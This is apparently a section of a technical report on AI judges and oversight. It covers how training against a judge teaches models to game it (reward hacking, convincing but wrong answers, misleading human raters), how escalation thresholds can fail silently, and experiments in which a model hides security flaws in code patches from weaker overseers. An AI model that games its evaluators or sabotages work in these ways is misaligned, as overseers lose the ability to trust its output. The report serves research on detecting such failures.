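In the experiments described so far, the judge graded a model without changing it. Developers also use judges to produce rewards for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This changes the answers the judge grades, so the abstention rate can change even if the judge stays the same.

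### How training removes the answers a judge doubts

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge confidently accepts it and 0 if the judge abstains because its confidence is below the threshold. Training then shifts probability from answers that earn 0 to answers that earn 1. Because the reward depends only on the judge's assessment, answers the judge doubts become rarer whether or not they are right.

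In an example with invented numbers, the judge confidently accepts 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones out of every 100, and abstains on the other 40. Training then makes each accepted answer four times as likely relative to each answer the judge abstained on. The weights of the three groups become 200, 40 and 40, or 71%, 14% and 14% of the total. Abstention has fallen from 40% to 14%, while confident errors have risen from 10% to 14% of all answers.

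The model may have improved. If half of the answers the judge abstained on were right, the model's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. If nine in ten were right, its accuracy falls from 86% to 84%, because training replaced those answers with approved ones that were slightly less accurate. Abstention falls by the same amount in both cases.

The result also depends on what a doubted answer earns. A common training objective is the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used this objective, and its exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. If a doubted answer earns r, an accepted answer gains on it by a factor of

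exp((1 − r)/λ).

The example's factor of four corresponds to r = 0 and λ of about 0.72. The table keeps λ fixed and varies r. In the last row, only I changes, with wrong answers that the judge accepts gaining eightfold instead of fourfold.

| Illustrative case | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Doubted (abstention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Doubted answers cost 1 (r = −1) | 80% | 16% | 4% |
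| Doubted answers earn nothing (r = 0) | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Doubted answers earn half (r = 0.5) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Doubted answers earn full reward (r = 1) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| r = 0, accepted wrong answers gain more | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

Penalising doubted answers nearly eliminates abstention, while giving them partial reward slows its fall. Giving them full reward preserves the abstention rate, but then training no longer favours accepted answers over doubted ones and the model learns nothing from the judge. In every row except the last, one in six delivered verdicts is wrong, because training treats right and wrong accepted answers alike.

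The last row is closer to what happens when the reward is the judge's confidence and wrong answers are more polished than right ones. The error rate among delivered verdicts rises from 17% to 29%, but the abstention rate is within two points of the harmless case, so an operator couldn't use it to tell the two cases apart.

The example assumes that the judge accepts some answers to a question and doubts others. Training selects among answers to the same question, so if the judge accepts every answer to 60 questions and doubts every answer to the other 40, there are no better answers to select and abstention stays at 40%. The abstentions that remain after training will therefore tend to be on questions where the model can't find an answer the judge accepts.

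Developers who reward abstention usually reward it in the model being trained, not in the judge. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes giving a model a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question, a larger reward if it also correctly explains what is missing, and a penalty for declining a question it could have solved. When a judge abstains, the model has given an answer but no one has judged it.

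### Reward over-optimisation, ensembles and human judges

Researchers studied this problem first in reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, so that they could measure "true" scores cheaply. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then trained language models against the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

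R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Beyond it, further training makes the answers worse while the score that the developer sees improves.

Larger reward models and more preference data gave better true scores. The size of the model being trained mattered less. When Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gap between imitation and true scores was almost the same, and the true scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. They tried only two sizes, but the result suggests that a more capable model doesn't necessarily exploit a judge faster.

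*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the effect changes with the amount of preference data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same problem with an AI judge. An automatic optimiser raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by echoing keywords that the judge favoured. In the same project, six rounds of refining another judge's prompt failed to solve the underlying problem.

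One remedy is to use several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning the model from each of five pretraining runs five separate times. The reward models agreed closely on familiar data, but when a language model was trained against one of them, their rankings of its new answers diverged. Disagreement therefore gave a warning, at least when some of the reward models weren't part of the reward.

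Rewarding the combined score of an ensemble helped too. In one test that picked the best of several summaries, an ensemble's choices beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single reward model. But the ensemble's members shared errors. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. All five members scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement among the members couldn't reveal the errors.

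Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. Training a model against an ensemble can move its answers away from that boundary, into a region where every member makes the same mistake. One of the methods they tested for combining the members' scores penalized disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation, but the differences between methods were generally small. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later attempts, many of which reduce computation by sharing most of the network between members, though the shared parts probably also cause shared errors.

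*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect measure of human approval learned to persuade human evaluators, too, even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers instead trained models on whether their answers were correct, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, these models gave unconvincing explanations, which led people to choose "unsure".

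In that experiment, human abstention rose because training improved the answers but not the explanations, while training on approval taught the model to remove people's doubts. Other detectors may work no better than doubt. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a probe trained to detect deliberately misleading answers didn't work on the misleading answers that emerged by accident.

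### Rewarding a judge's confidence

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used the judge's confidence as the reward. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems. Most of the judges were larger than these models, and none had reference answers. Wang calibrated each judge's confidence on the untrained models' answers, so at the start of training it was a reasonable guide to whether an answer was correct.

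When the smaller model was trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. At least 72% of the accepted answers were wrong after training, compared with at least 42% before. In one accepted answer, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer a confidence of 0.82, above the 0.80 threshold in the earlier examples.

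Wang then replaced the judge with an answer key. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with the answer key.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts. The model accepted 72% of its answers before training and 94% afterwards, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead left its acceptance rate almost unchanged. Zhou had limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When it could reason at length, about 84% of its answers were right, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. This left fewer errors for the judge to accept, but it still accepted 54% of them.

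Neither experiment let the judge abstain. The rising acceptance fits the selection effect, but how far abstention would fall is still an inference.

### What a model inherits from its judge

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) separates the errors that stay on the training questions from those that spread to new ones. The study covers 814 training runs of two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The students answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the student on about 750 others.

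Five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters estimated the probability that a student's answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer. For comparison, other students trained with an answer key, with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, or with a judge that saw the reference. The judges never abstained. They rejected any answer whose probability was below the threshold, so the student got no reward for an answer the judge doubted.

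The threshold greatly changed the students' behaviour. The table shows Llama's results on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. The last column gives the share of capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the student knew before training but declined to name afterwards.

| Training signal | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Known capitals declined |
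|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% | 2% |
| Judge, threshold 0.50 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Judge, threshold 0.80 | 68% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| Judge, threshold 0.94 | 50% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| Judge, threshold 0.98 | 38% | under 1% | 61% | 98% |

At the default threshold of 0.50, the judge accepted about half of the untrained student's wrong answers, and the student learned to answer nearly everything. Raising the threshold almost eliminated wrong answers, but at 0.98 the judge also rejected more than half of the right ones. Telling the judge to accept only answers it was certain of barely changed its verdicts.

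The students learned to decline whole categories of questions from very few examples. Llama's training questions included twelve capitals of former states that it answered correctly, and the strictest judge rejected eleven of those answers. The judge gave "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic a 0.96 probability of being correct, just short of the threshold. Llama had also known 187 such capitals that weren't in its training questions, and after training it declined to name 98% of them. It still knew most of them, because it named 94% correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

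They confirmed the cause by copying the judge's verdicts at the 0.80 threshold and changing only those twelve. With all twelve accepted, Llama declined to answer 5% of the questions about former-state capitals, and with all twelve rejected it declined 90%. It said "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary test questions in the first case and 6% in the second, so the overall rate didn't reveal that abstention on those capitals had nearly disappeared. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges were uncertain about the same capitals.

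The students often exaggerated differences in their judges' confidence. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The student it trained declined 89% of the first group and only 5% of the second, so a difference of degree in the judge became close to a rule in the student.

Wrong verdicts on individual answers carried over to new questions much less. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The students had memorised those answers one question at a time. Correct verdicts didn't carry over much either. On new questions, training with the answer key or the strongest judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training a student on its own majority answers without a judge.

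Wang and Zhou found that errors did spread to new questions, perhaps because their models wrote out full solutions rather than answers of a few words. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer spreads readily. When their judge favoured long answers, the students wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs, and a convincing style of solution may spread in the same way. Yue and Vance also penalised their students for moving far from the starting model, which Wang and Zhou didn't.

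Raising the credit for "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.85 while leaving the threshold at 0.50 avoided the blind spot, but two of the judges were too lenient for it to teach much caution. The Qwen student trained with the Qwen judge said "I don't know" to 17% of PopQA questions and got 33% wrong, while one trained with the answer key said it to 38% and got 16% wrong. The higher credit can't discourage a wrong answer that the judge reliably accepts, because that answer still earns 1. Each result comes from only one or two runs.

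If Yue and Vance's judges had been able to abstain, a student trained with a strict threshold would have given them little reason to, because it would have stopped giving the answers they doubted, including many correct ones. Abstentions and confident errors would both have fallen, the opposite of the pattern under a lenient judge.

### A stronger model that never trained against the judge

A model can also get stronger without training against its judge, for example if a company buys a new model and keeps the old judge. Wang's data allow a limited comparison, because the same judges graded both sizes of model before and after training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

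| Judge | 0.5B model, untrained | 1.5B model, untrained | 0.5B model, trained | 1.5B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 56% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 54% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 36% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 22% | 47% | 54% |

Before any training against the judge, moving from the smaller model to the larger one, which was almost twice as accurate, raised the share of errors the judge missed by 6 to 11 points. Training against the judge raised it by 31 to 60 points. The comparison understates the effect of a stronger model because Wang set a separate threshold for each model so that the judge accepted 80% of that model's right answers, which removes any extra leniency towards the stronger model. Without this adjustment the rise can be much larger, as it was for the large open judge in Zhou and colleagues' fifteen-model experiment.

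In some of Wang's comparisons, the judge's quality mattered more than its advantage over the model. The 0.5B model was further behind its 3B judge than the 1.5B model was behind its 7B judge, but it was 3.5 times quicker to reach the point where it fooled its judge on half of the errors the judge had initially caught. With twelve combinations of judge and model, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of its advantage.

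Abstention is a more trustworthy sign when the model has never trained against the judge. Nothing has pushed such a model's answers away from the ones the judge doubts, so a harder or stranger answer can still lower the judge's confidence, though JEV's nearly flat abstention rate on another model's answers showed that it may not. During training against the judge, a falling abstention rate is expected whether the model is getting better or only more convincing, so it shouldn't reassure anyone. A rise would be more surprising, and an operator should first check whether the questions have changed.

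A model trained against a different judge falls between these cases. Zhou tested a 14-billion-parameter judge that had played no part in training a 4-billion-parameter model. The judge accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. An operator who buys a model may not know which judges its developer used, so they can't assume its answers are free of this kind of selection.

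## What a judge falling behind does to escalation

A weak judge can still be useful if a stronger judge or a person takes over the cases it would get wrong. Escalation passes on the cases the judge doubts, so it works only while those include most of its errors. When a judge falls behind the model it evaluates, it may no longer doubt most of the cases it gets wrong, and even a carefully calibrated system can fail.

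### Escalation with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues turned escalation into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a target, such as delivered verdicts matching the human majority at least 85% of the time, and accepts a small chance (10% in their experiments) that the procedure sets the threshold too low to meet it. The procedure then sets the threshold using about 500 human-labelled cases.

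The search starts at a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and moves down. At each step, the operator counts the delivered verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the sample size. The search ends when this upper limit exceeds the permitted error rate.

Suppose the permitted error rate is 10%. At a threshold of 0.90, a hypothetical judge decides 200 of 500 cases and gets 10 wrong. Its error rate is 5%, with an upper limit of about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. At 0.85, the judge decides 300 cases and gets 24 wrong. Its error rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 10.4%, so this threshold fails. The operator has to stay at 0.90 and let the judge abstain on 60% of cases, although 0.85 might well have been good enough. More labelled cases would narrow the margin and reduce abstentions.

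Each judge in a chain has its own confidence threshold and sends the cases below it to the next judge. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model, first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. Cases below GPT-4's threshold got no verdict. They tested the chain on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. With a target of 85%, the chain ruled on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the delivered verdicts.

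GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. When the researchers used its uncalibrated confidence with a threshold of 0.85, it met the target in only 0.1% of the splits.

Someone still has to deal with the 36.8% of cases that got no verdict, and these are harder for people too. In extra human ratings that Jung and colleagues collected, people agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on cases where the chain abstained and 90.2% of the time on the others. A single reviewer's ruling on an escalated preference case is therefore less certain than usual.

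### Why a new evaluated model breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Roughly, if someone shuffled the two groups together, you couldn't tell from a case which group it came from. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, a similar method for pairwise comparison, point out that under this assumption the limit on errors holds however weak the judge is, though a weak judge abstains more.

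Evaluating a new model breaks the calibration's assumption because the new model's answers come from a different source. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the task, the judge or the evaluated model requires recalibration. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes fully relaxing the assumption as an open problem. Calibration measures how reliable the judge is above the threshold at the time of the test, and if that reliability later drops, the abstention rate won't show it.

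Breaking the assumption doesn't always cause harm. Saeed and colleagues ran 27 tests on changed tasks and option lists, with a target error rate of 10%. When they estimated risk from several signals, such as the margin between the top two options, the delivered error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 tests. Even a valid guarantee could have failed in about 3, since the procedure allowed a 10% chance of failure. When they used only the probability of the top option, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests.

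Other methods do worse, and their robustness may not carry over from one model to another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested guarantees on the factual accuracy of generated text. With some scoring methods, the guarantee seemed to hold after a change in the calibration data when Qwen3-4B did the scoring, but with Llama-3.2-3B it frequently failed on all three datasets.

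Jung and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when the evaluated model changes. They randomly split the models in Chatbot Arena into two groups, calibrated on one group's answers, and tested on the other's.

| Target agreement | Abstention, same models | Abstention, unseen models | Runs that met the target, unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.9% | 27.9% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 36.8% | 44.6% | 91.0% |
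| 90% | 51.9% | 68.2% | 90.7% |

The guarantee held, and the only drawback was more abstention. This is reassuring for an operator who replaces one model with another of similar ability. But because the split was random, the unseen models were on average no stronger than the familiar ones, so the test is weak evidence about a model better than all those in the calibration set. Such a model may make mistakes of a kind new to the judge. The test also measured agreement with people's preferences, and people can be fooled by the same polished mistakes.

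### A visible failure and a silent one

If the judge's confidence drops on the new model's answers, the failure is visible because the judge abstains more often. Reviewers get more cases than they can handle, but the verdicts the judge still gives may be as good as before. In the extreme case, it gives almost no verdicts and is useless. Badshah and colleagues calibrated four small judges to a 5% error rate on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Every judge then abstained on at least 99% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the stronger of the two evaluated models.

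If the judge's confidence stays high as it falls behind, the abstention rate stays flat, the reviewers' workload doesn't change, and confident errors go through unnoticed. Reviewers see only the cases below the confidence threshold, so an operator could collect hundreds of their rulings a day and learn nothing directly about the verdicts the judge delivered.

A visible failure gives the operator a chance to respond, but a common-sense response can make it silent.

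### How a full review queue hides the problem

Suppose a judge handles 10,000 cases a day and the company's reviewers can check 500. The judge abstains when its confidence is below 0.80, which happens in 5% of cases, so reviewers can check them all. Then the company upgrades the evaluated model, and abstention rises to 12%, or 1,200 cases. To keep the queue at 500, a manager lowers the threshold until the judge abstains on 5% again. Reviewers now get the 500 least confident cases, and the other 700 go through unchecked.

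The table also assumes that 4% of the verdicts above 0.80 are wrong, and 35% of the 700.

| Illustrative day | Before the upgrade | After, threshold kept | After, threshold lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to reviewers | 500 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Cases reviewers can't get to | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Delivered verdicts | 9,500 | 8,800 | 9,500 |
| Wrong delivered verdicts | 380 (4.0%) | 352 (4.0%) | 597 (6.3%) |

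After the manager's change, the daily report again shows 500 reviews and a 5% abstention rate, as it did before the upgrade, but the company delivers 217 more wrong verdicts a day. A judge that had never become less confident but got 6.3% of its delivered verdicts wrong would produce the same report. The change also cancels any guarantee, because it applied only to the calibrated threshold.

The abstention rate also stops measuring anything about the judge if the company always moves the threshold to fill the queue. The rate will stay at 5% because it depends only on the number of reviewers. The threshold is then the useful number, and it is easy to record. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 in a month would show that the judge is less sure of its verdicts, but it wouldn't reveal errors that the judge makes with unchanged confidence.

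If the company kept the threshold, the backlog would grow by 700 cases a day and reach 21,000 after 30 days, which is 42 days of work for the reviewers. The company could block every unreviewed answer, but that would block correct ones too. It could also hire more reviewers, or go back to the old model until it has recalibrated the judge. Lowering the threshold is the cheapest option and the only one whose drawback doesn't appear in the daily report, so the company is likely to be tempted by it.

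### Searching for evidence before abstaining

Giving the judge more information can shorten the queue. In Badshah and colleagues' method, the judge first rules from memory. If it is too uncertain, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The judge abstains only if it is still too uncertain. The researchers set the two uncertainty thresholds together, on 1,000 labelled answers for each evaluated model and benchmark, to keep the error rate among delivered verdicts below a target.

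Search greatly reduced abstention. The table shows results on Natural Questions with an error target of 20% for two evaluated models, Qwen3-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B.

| Judge | From memory: abstention on Qwen3-8B / Llama-70B answers | With search: abstention on Qwen3-8B / Llama-70B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99% / 93% | 86% / 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% / 78% | 18% / 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% / 88% | 19% / 49% |
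| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% / 98% | 17% / 68% |

For three of the four judges, search helped much less with the stronger model. Across all four benchmarks, judges with search abstained more often on the stronger model in 12 of 16 judge-benchmark combinations. An operator who had planned the number of reviewers around the weaker model would have had too few.

When the judges worked from memory, they abstained more on the stronger model's answers in 7 of the 16 combinations and less in 8. The two judges that abstained less, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, were 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate on the stronger model's answers, possibly just because more of those answers were right. So even after recalibration for each model, which removes most of the silent failure, the abstention rate didn't reliably rise with the strength of the evaluated model. It followed the judge's overall accuracy, which can improve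 while the judge catches a smaller share of mistakes.

Search also has limits as a remedy. It made the judge more uncertain in 14% to 29% of cases, though the second threshold sends these to abstention. It is better suited to checking facts than to finding a gap in an argument. Most importantly, the system searches only when the judge is unsure, so a confident error never triggers a search. Badshah and colleagues left the abstained cases out of their experiments rather than sending them to human reviewers, so their results don't show whether reviewers could have kept up or would have ruled correctly.

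Their guarantee did hold when the search results changed. They repeated the searches about three months later, when the top results were considerably different, and applied the old thresholds. The error rate stayed below the target and abstention hardly changed. New search results of similar quality seem to matter much less than a new model under evaluation.

### Conservative defaults

Another approach is to make the system more cautious when something looks wrong. Saeed and colleagues apply their strictest threshold to any input unlike their calibration data, and to all inputs after an alarm. This changed little in their tests. They note that unfamiliar inputs are more likely to produce errors after some changes, such as a switch to tasks with many more options, but not after others. A stricter threshold also increases abstention, so it requires spare reviewers when the system may already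 be in trouble.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the level of caution from results instead. Their system covers an AI agent that proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default. Weaker models score each action, and the system subtracts a penalty from any action whose scores differ from the default's. The strength of the penalty, λ, changes after every step:

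λ_new = λ_old + η × (loss − α),

where η is a step size, α is the permitted rate of bad outcomes, and the loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. If α is 5%, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.95η and each good outcome lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 good outcomes to cancel a bad one. If bad outcomes are more frequent than that, λ keeps rising until the system always chooses the default.

They tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote three patches for each, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The overseers were ten separate calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each given the patch and four random files from the project. The default was the patch that had taken the least work.

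| Method | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Weak overseers kept the rate of flawed patches close to the target, but at the 5% target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the default alone.

This method doesn't need new cases to resemble old ones. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of deployed flaws stayed within about two points of the target. This is possible because the method receives the true outcome of every action it takes. A judge's operator could use the same rule, raising the confidence threshold after each confident error and lowering it slightly after each correct verdict, with "hold the answer back" as the default. But the operator would need to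 know which delivered verdicts were wrong, and usually uses a judge because that information is hard to get.

Overman and Bayati show that delayed feedback does little damage in the long run, and neither does random error, as long as it averages out. A second AI judge's errors might not average out. If both judges accept the same false answers, the system would count those verdicts as right and gradually become less cautious. Overman and Bayati also warn that the method controls a long-run rate, so it is poorly suited to extremely rare disasters.

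### Stronger judges further up the chain

Escalating to a better judge, the most obvious remedy, adds accuracy only if that judge is right where the weaker one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded the same 5,003 human-graded items, such as one criterion for one essay.

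When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if the errors had been independent. The figures for the Decider were 86.5% and 47.9%. A chain that began with either decision model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight. Each company's more expensive model repeated the same errors, and using these models as the second judge gained at most 1.7 points.

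Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about how to grade. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because people followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. Either way, an operator who wants verdicts that match people's has a problem, because the next judge in the chain would probably differ from people in the same way.

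A much stronger second judge does correct errors. When Li and colleagues sent the cases JEV doubted to GPT-6 Astra, the chain made almost as few errors on one set of JudgeBench pairs as Astra alone. The chain cost less than using Astra for everything but was no more accurate. This approach also requires a model much stronger than the first judge, which a company may not have if it is evaluating the strongest model available.

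*Nested oversight* is a proposal for that situation. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and gave each model an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

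1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Each game has its own ratings, and the researchers measured how these changed with a model's general ability, which they took from its Chatbot Arena rating. They then estimated the chance of success when the strongest opponent was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

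| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so the result is only slightly better than chance. The estimates fall further as the gap between the judge and the model grows.

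More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If game ratings rise point for point with general ability and the total gap is 400 points, the formula gives these results for different numbers of equal steps.

| Overseer's advantage over an equally able opponent (illustrative) | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% |
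| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

When checking is no easier than deceiving, splitting the ability gap between overseer and model into two steps gives each step a 24% chance of success, compared with 9% for a single step, but the chance that both succeed is only 6%. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best in this case. A chain of overseers helps when checking is easier, so that an overseer would usually beat an opponent of its own ability.

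These estimates are rough. They come from playing single steps and multiplying the results, which assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The models were also told to be deceptive rather than trained to be, and many of the planted backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often a real chain would fail.

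## Checks that show whether a judge has fallen behind

An abstention rate measures how often a judge declines to give a verdict. An operator also needs to know how often the judge's verdicts are wrong, and what share of the evaluated model's mistakes the judge accepts. Measuring both requires some cases where the right answer is known. These can be cases that people have labeled, mistakes that the operator has planted, or tasks that a program can check.

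### Random audits of delivered verdicts

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of delivered verdicts as right or wrong, which gives an estimate of the error rate among delivered verdicts. Escalated cases can't replace this sample because they are the ones the judge doubted. The smaller the change in error rate the operator wants to notice, the more verdicts people need to label.

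Suppose the error rate was 5% when the operator calibrated the judge, and the operator wants to know if it has risen to 10%. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Under the normal approximation, this takes

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

labelled verdicts, where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. For 5% and 10%, the bracket is (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300) / 0.05 = 12.2, and its square is about 149, so 150 labels are enough. The alarm sounds if at least 12 of the 150 verdicts are wrong. The approximation is a little rough at this size. With a cutoff of 12, the exact chance of a false alarm is 7%. A cutoff of 13 lowers it to 4% but also lowers the chance of detecting the rise from 83% to 75%.

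| Rise in the error rate | Labelled verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | about 45 |
| 5% to 10% | about 150 |
| 4% to 6.3% | about 525 |
| 5% to 7% | about 820 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 8,000 |

The manager who lowered the threshold to shorten the review queue caused the rise from 4% to 6.3%. Detecting that rise would have taken about one day of the reviewers' time. The last row shows that rare disasters are much harder to audit. The table assumes that the operator knows the old error rate exactly. If that rate is estimated from an earlier audit, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 340 labels in each audit.

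These numbers apply to a single test on a fixed sample. Repeating the test whenever a new label arrives makes a false alarm more likely. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a repeated test of this kind raised a false alarm on 75% of 60 simulated streams of judge scores in which nothing changed.

A running score avoids this problem. It starts at 1, doubles after each wrong verdict and is multiplied by 0.947 after each right one, because a wrong verdict is twice as likely at a 10% error rate as at 5%, and a right one is 0.947 times as likely. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and by a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the rate is 10%, the score reaches 20 after 145 to 180 verdicts on average. Li's tests use the same principle. The operator should restart the score when the evaluated model changes,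 since a long run of right verdicts pushes it towards zero and delays a later alarm.

A judge's error rate can fall even while the judge accepts a larger share of the wrong answers, so auditors should record whether each answer was correct as well as whether the verdict was. Detecting a fall in the judge's true negative rate from 70% to 50% takes about 35 wrong answers. A random sample of about 230 answers should contain that many if 15% of the model's answers are wrong, but the sample needs to be about 3,500 if only 1% are wrong.

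The auditors also have to be accurate. If they overlook half of the judge's mistakes, a rise in its error rate from 5% to 10% looks like a rise from 2.5% to 5%, which takes about 310 labels to detect instead of 150. If the auditors miss the new model's mistakes as often as the judge does, the audited error rate may not rise at all.

### Planted errors

Most of a good model's answers are right, so random audits must cover many answers to find the mistakes a judge misses. An operator can instead take answers known to be right, insert one mistake into each, and count how many the judge rejects. Every answer in the test is then wrong, so 35 of them can supply as many mistakes as 3,500 audited answers from a model that is wrong 1% of the time. The operator should also record the judge's confidence, which shows how many planted mistakes it would have accepted without abstaining.

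*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, ran a careful version of this test by planting one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. Half were one-digit slips in an intermediate value, and half misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit. Each judge saw the altered step and the original step separately. It got credit only if it flagged the altered step and not the original, so a judge that objected to everything would have scored zero.

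It is hard to make planted mistakes resemble real ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. To make the bugs harder to find, they asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers describe the inserted bugs as quite different from the errors that models make naturally, since they were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs that contractors had already caught. Because the contractors chose bugs that a critic could miss, a catch rate on such a set is better for comparing two judges than for estimating how many natural errors either one misses.

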